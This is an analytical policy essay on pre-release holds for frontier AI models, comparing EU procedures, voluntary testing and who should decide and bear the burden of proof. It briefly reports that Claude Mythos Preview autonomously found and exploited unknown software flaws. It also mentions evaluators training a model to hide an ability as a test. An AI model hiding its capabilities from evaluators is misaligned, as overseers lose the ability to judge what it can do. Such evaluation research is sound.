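Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 at once and published the weights 11 days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A gap like this is useful because evaluators can test the hosted model while the developer can still withhold the weights. Eleven days is very short, though, and tests through an interface may not show what someone could do by retraining the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common standard for when a developer should publish the weights of an advanced model.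 The EU Code emphasises safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is difficult. A developer should therefore need much better evidence of safety to publish weights than to open a hosted service.

Published weights also reduce what other developers gain by withholding their models, because withholding delays an attacker only until they can get an adequate substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shortened any advantage an American lab could get from withholding a similar model.

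### How Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic was worried enough about Claude Mythos Preview to spend 24 hours reviewing an early version for misalignment before allowing widespread internal use, a step it had never taken before, according to the model's system card. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. In later tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself.

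On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered them up to $100 million in free use for defensive security work.

Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to restrict the model. The company judged catastrophic risks to be low overall, and it restricted the model largely because attackers could use the same skills as defenders. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi counts it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 out of general caution, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had much better evidence, in the form of working attacks on real software.

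Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after one month, and according to R&D World, Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor guide to when a restriction like this can safely end.

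The restriction also prevented organisations outside the programme, such as hospitals and small software companies, from using the model to check their own systems. Anthropic reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by adding about 150 organisations in June and opening three tiers of vetted access in October. Willison was among those left out, but in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* he still considered extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off. That seems right for a restriction lasting months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so a much longer restriction would have protected fewer people.

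It is less clear how Anthropic decided that it could release a model of this class to the public. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards were presumably almost ready on 2 June, but the April announcement had set no measurable condition for wider release, so outsiders had no standard to check them against.

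### Three timetables

The table adds up the working days taken by the steps in two EU measures and a voluntary test. It marks whether each number is set by law, based on what evaluators have done, or assumed.

| Step | EU restriction | EU interim measure | One-week voluntary test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 5 (assumption) | 0, using documents already in hand (assumption) | 2 (assumption) |
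| Testing or checking evidence | 20 (assumption, from the EU Code's example) | 3 (assumption) | 5 (record) |
| Drafting | 5 (assumption) | 2 (assumption) | 1 (assumption) |
| Hearing | 10 (law) | 10, or 0 if too urgent (law) | None |
| Developer's decision | None | None | 2 (assumption) |
| Total | 40 | 15, or 5 if urgent | 10 |
| Calendar days | About 56 | About 21, or 7 if urgent | About 14 |

Only the hearing has a legal minimum, which comes from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*. The European Commission sets the time limit for access case by case, and no rule sets how long its own tests or drafting should take. The five days of voluntary testing roughly match the week that CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.6.

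The EU restriction would take 56 days, longer than the typical 49 days between a leading lab's frontier releases. The Commission could finish its case just after the developer had moved its customers to a newer model, and would then need to run at least a short test of the newer model. The interim measure is much faster because the Commission can skip the full evaluation, but it requires a prima facie infringement instead. The voluntary route is quick because a developer can postpone its own launch without giving anyone a hearing, but the developer can also ignore the evaluation's result.

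All three totals leave out the time before the evaluator or regulator decides to act. If the AI Office took the full two weeks to respond to a qualified alert before asking for access, imposing the restriction would take 70 days. The warning about the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute, longer than the entire EU procedure.

The next table changes one step of the EU restriction at a time and leaves the others as they were.

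| Step | Shorter version | Total in calendar days | Longer version | Total in calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (5) | 1 day | 50 | 65 days, roughly ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 | 140 |
| Testing (20) | 5 days | 35 | 30 days, for new deception tests | 70 |
| Drafting (5) | 2 days | 52 | 10 days | 63 |
| Hearing (10) | None, if urgent | 42 | 20 days, with a second round of comments | 70 |

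Cutting the tests saves the most time but would leave the Commission with weaker evidence to defend in court. Slow access to the model does the most damage. ENISA was negotiating for access without legal powers, so an Article 92 order should work faster, though no public case shows by how much.

The Commission could save 15 working days by drafting its decision and hearing the developer while the tests are still running. This is better than cutting the tests from 20 days to five, which would save the same amount of time but produce less evidence. With this overlap, the procedure would take about 35 calendar days, though a surprising late result may require another round of comments.

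### A simple decision rule

Suppose a developer or regulator is considering a 20-day hold to test a model. Let p be the chance that the model is truly dangerous. The hold costs 40 units, releasing a truly dangerous model costs 1,000, and the tests catch 80% of such models. All these numbers are invented. The hold pays on average when the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

p × 0.8 × 1,000 > 40

This is true when p exceeds 5%. The rule assumes that someone acts on a bad result and thereby prevents all the harm.

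False alarms raise the threshold. If the tests wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and each mistake costs a further 100 units in lost use and needless repairs, the condition becomes:

800p > 40 + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 100

The hold is now worthwhile when p exceeds about 6.2%. If the tests flag 30% of safe models, the threshold rises to 8.4%. Other changes have a larger effect, as the table shows for the original rule without false alarms.

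| Change to the original example | The hold pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Tests catch only 40% of dangerous models | 10% |
| Half the harm would happen anyway, through a rival's model | 10% |
| Withdrawing the model after release would still prevent 70% of the harm | 17% |

The last row applies to hosted models. A developer that can quickly notice misuse and switch a model off has less reason to hold it back. Once the weights are published, the developer can't switch the model off, so the threshold stays at 5%. The same suspicion can therefore justify holding back weights but not a hosted service.

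A hold also has to be better than a shorter one. Suppose a five-day test costs 10 units and catches 40% of dangerous models. It is worth running if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2.5%. Another 15 days of testing cost 30 units and catch another 40%, so they are worth adding only if the chance exceeds 7.5%. At 5%, the full 20-day test just breaks even under the original rule, but the five-day test is clearly better. This is a good reason to start with quick tests and continue only if there is still reason to worry.

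The rule can also help interpret a test result. If 10% of models like this one are dangerous, and the tests catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, a model that fails has a 47% chance of being dangerous. That is more than enough to justify a longer hold or a second test, but permanently banning every model that fails would be wrong more often than right. A model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous.

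The chance of danger and the cost of a disaster are the hardest numbers to estimate. Frontier models haven't existed long enough to show how often one causes a catastrophe, and each new model differs from those before it. Two careful experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten on either number, which is enough to reverse the decision. The share of dangerous models that tests catch is also hard to estimate because evaluators rarely learn about the ones they missed, but they can at least train a model to hide an ability and see whether colleagues find it. The cost of a hold is easier to estimate, because developers know roughly what they earn from a launch and users can often keep working with the previous model.

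### What delay has cost Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* has the best data on delayed releases. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law.

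John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to consider such delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). This is reasonable, particularly since a company that finds a rule too burdensome may skip a market. A 20-day procedure could then keep a model from Europeans for far longer than 20 days.

But the study counts delays and doesn't measure the harm they did, so it can't show whether a hold does 40 units of harm or 400. Its most striking case is Claude 3 Opus, which reached Europeans as a web app 71 days after Americans, while it was the most capable model available. That delay is longer than the EU restriction in the first timetable. Yet European developers could build on the model from the first day, so businesses lost less than the length of the delay suggests. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI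 found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in either market.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, though its data end before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier to European access. Regional delays leave European companies behind their American competitors. A worldwide hold before launch puts Europe at less of a disadvantage because everyone waits, but it denies the model's benefits to many more people.

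### Who should decide

The argument for leaving the decision to the developer is that its staff know the model best and can postpone a launch within hours without proving that anyone broke the law. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview also shows that a company will sometimes do more than its own rules require.

The developer bears the losses from a delay, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous release. If the developer expected to bear only 200 of the example's 1,000 units of harm, it would hold back the model only when the chance of danger exceeded 25%. An honest company that counted only its own losses would therefore release a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous. Companies may also fail to follow their own rules. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic omitted a disclosure that its policy required for that model.

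Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent evaluators should verify whether a system meets set requirements, publish what they find either way, and leave it to others to decide which risks justify intervention. This is convincing, because a test can measure how often a model completes an attack but not how much risk a society should accept. Evaluators with the power to block a launch might also get less voluntary cooperation from developers. The case for giving them that power is that they have less money at stake than developers and understand best what a test can't show. The public also seems to like the idea, since Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of Americans would trust independent experts to develop guardrails for AI.

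A regulator can apply published rules to every company, give reasons and defend them in court. It can also use outside expertise without handing over the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside checks on the NSA, modelled on the federal programme for approving cloud services, works this way. But a regulator is slow, as the 56-day timetable shows, and a small office may never assess most models.

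A minister can weigh matters outside a regulator's remit, such as secret intelligence about an attacker or the effect on an ally. Voters can hold a minister responsible for a bad decision. Ministers can also act quickly, as the American order in June showed. But they are the most likely to favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and secrecy makes this hard to detect. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's unpublished framework as a de facto licensing system and said it was unclear even which models it covered.

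A regulator seems the best choice for decisions that bind a developer, provided it can act within weeks. Developers should remain free to be stricter than the regulator requires. Ministers need a power to act in real emergencies, but it should expire quickly unless the regulator or a court confirms it.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Tests often end without a clear answer, as Apollo Research's did with Claude Opus 4.6. The launch must then wait if the developer has to prove that the model is safe, but it goes ahead if the authority has to prove that the model is dangerous.

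The developer should bear the burden of proof because it holds the training records, decides how much access evaluators get and profits from the release. It can also respond to uncertainty by paying for more tests or adding safeguards. A rule that favours release when the evidence is unclear gives the developer a reason not to clarify it, for example by limiting evaluators' access.

No developer can prove that a danger is absent. If an authority could demand proof of safety without saying what would count as proof, it could keep any model off the market by remaining unconvinced. Small companies would suffer most, since they can't afford months of extra tests. Waiting is also certain to do some harm, while the danger may not exist. These are good reasons to make the authority prove its case, and EU law already goes some way towards this by requiring the authority to state the exact grounds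 for a restriction.

Who bears the burden of proof should probably depend on whether anyone can undo the decision. A developer should have to show, before publishing weights, that the model meets a standard set in advance, such as a maximum success rate on particular attacks after experts have tried to remove its refusals. If thousands of businesses already use a hosted model, the authority should have to show a serious danger before ordering its withdrawal. For a new hosted model, it seems fair to let the authority impose a short hold on reasonable suspicion, with the burden of proof passing to the authority when the hold ends.

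The decision should also depend on why the tests were inconclusive. If evaluators had only three days because the developer provided access late, the developer should wait until they finish. If they had a month but the authority failed to hire enough staff, the hold should end on time. Both sides will argue about whose fault a delay was, so they should keep a dated log of access requests and replies.

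Nobody should treat an inconclusive test as a pass. In the earlier example, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 2.4%, but an inconclusive test leaves it at 10%. That remaining risk may justify another hold, but only if the evaluators have a different test or better access that is likely to produce a conclusive result.
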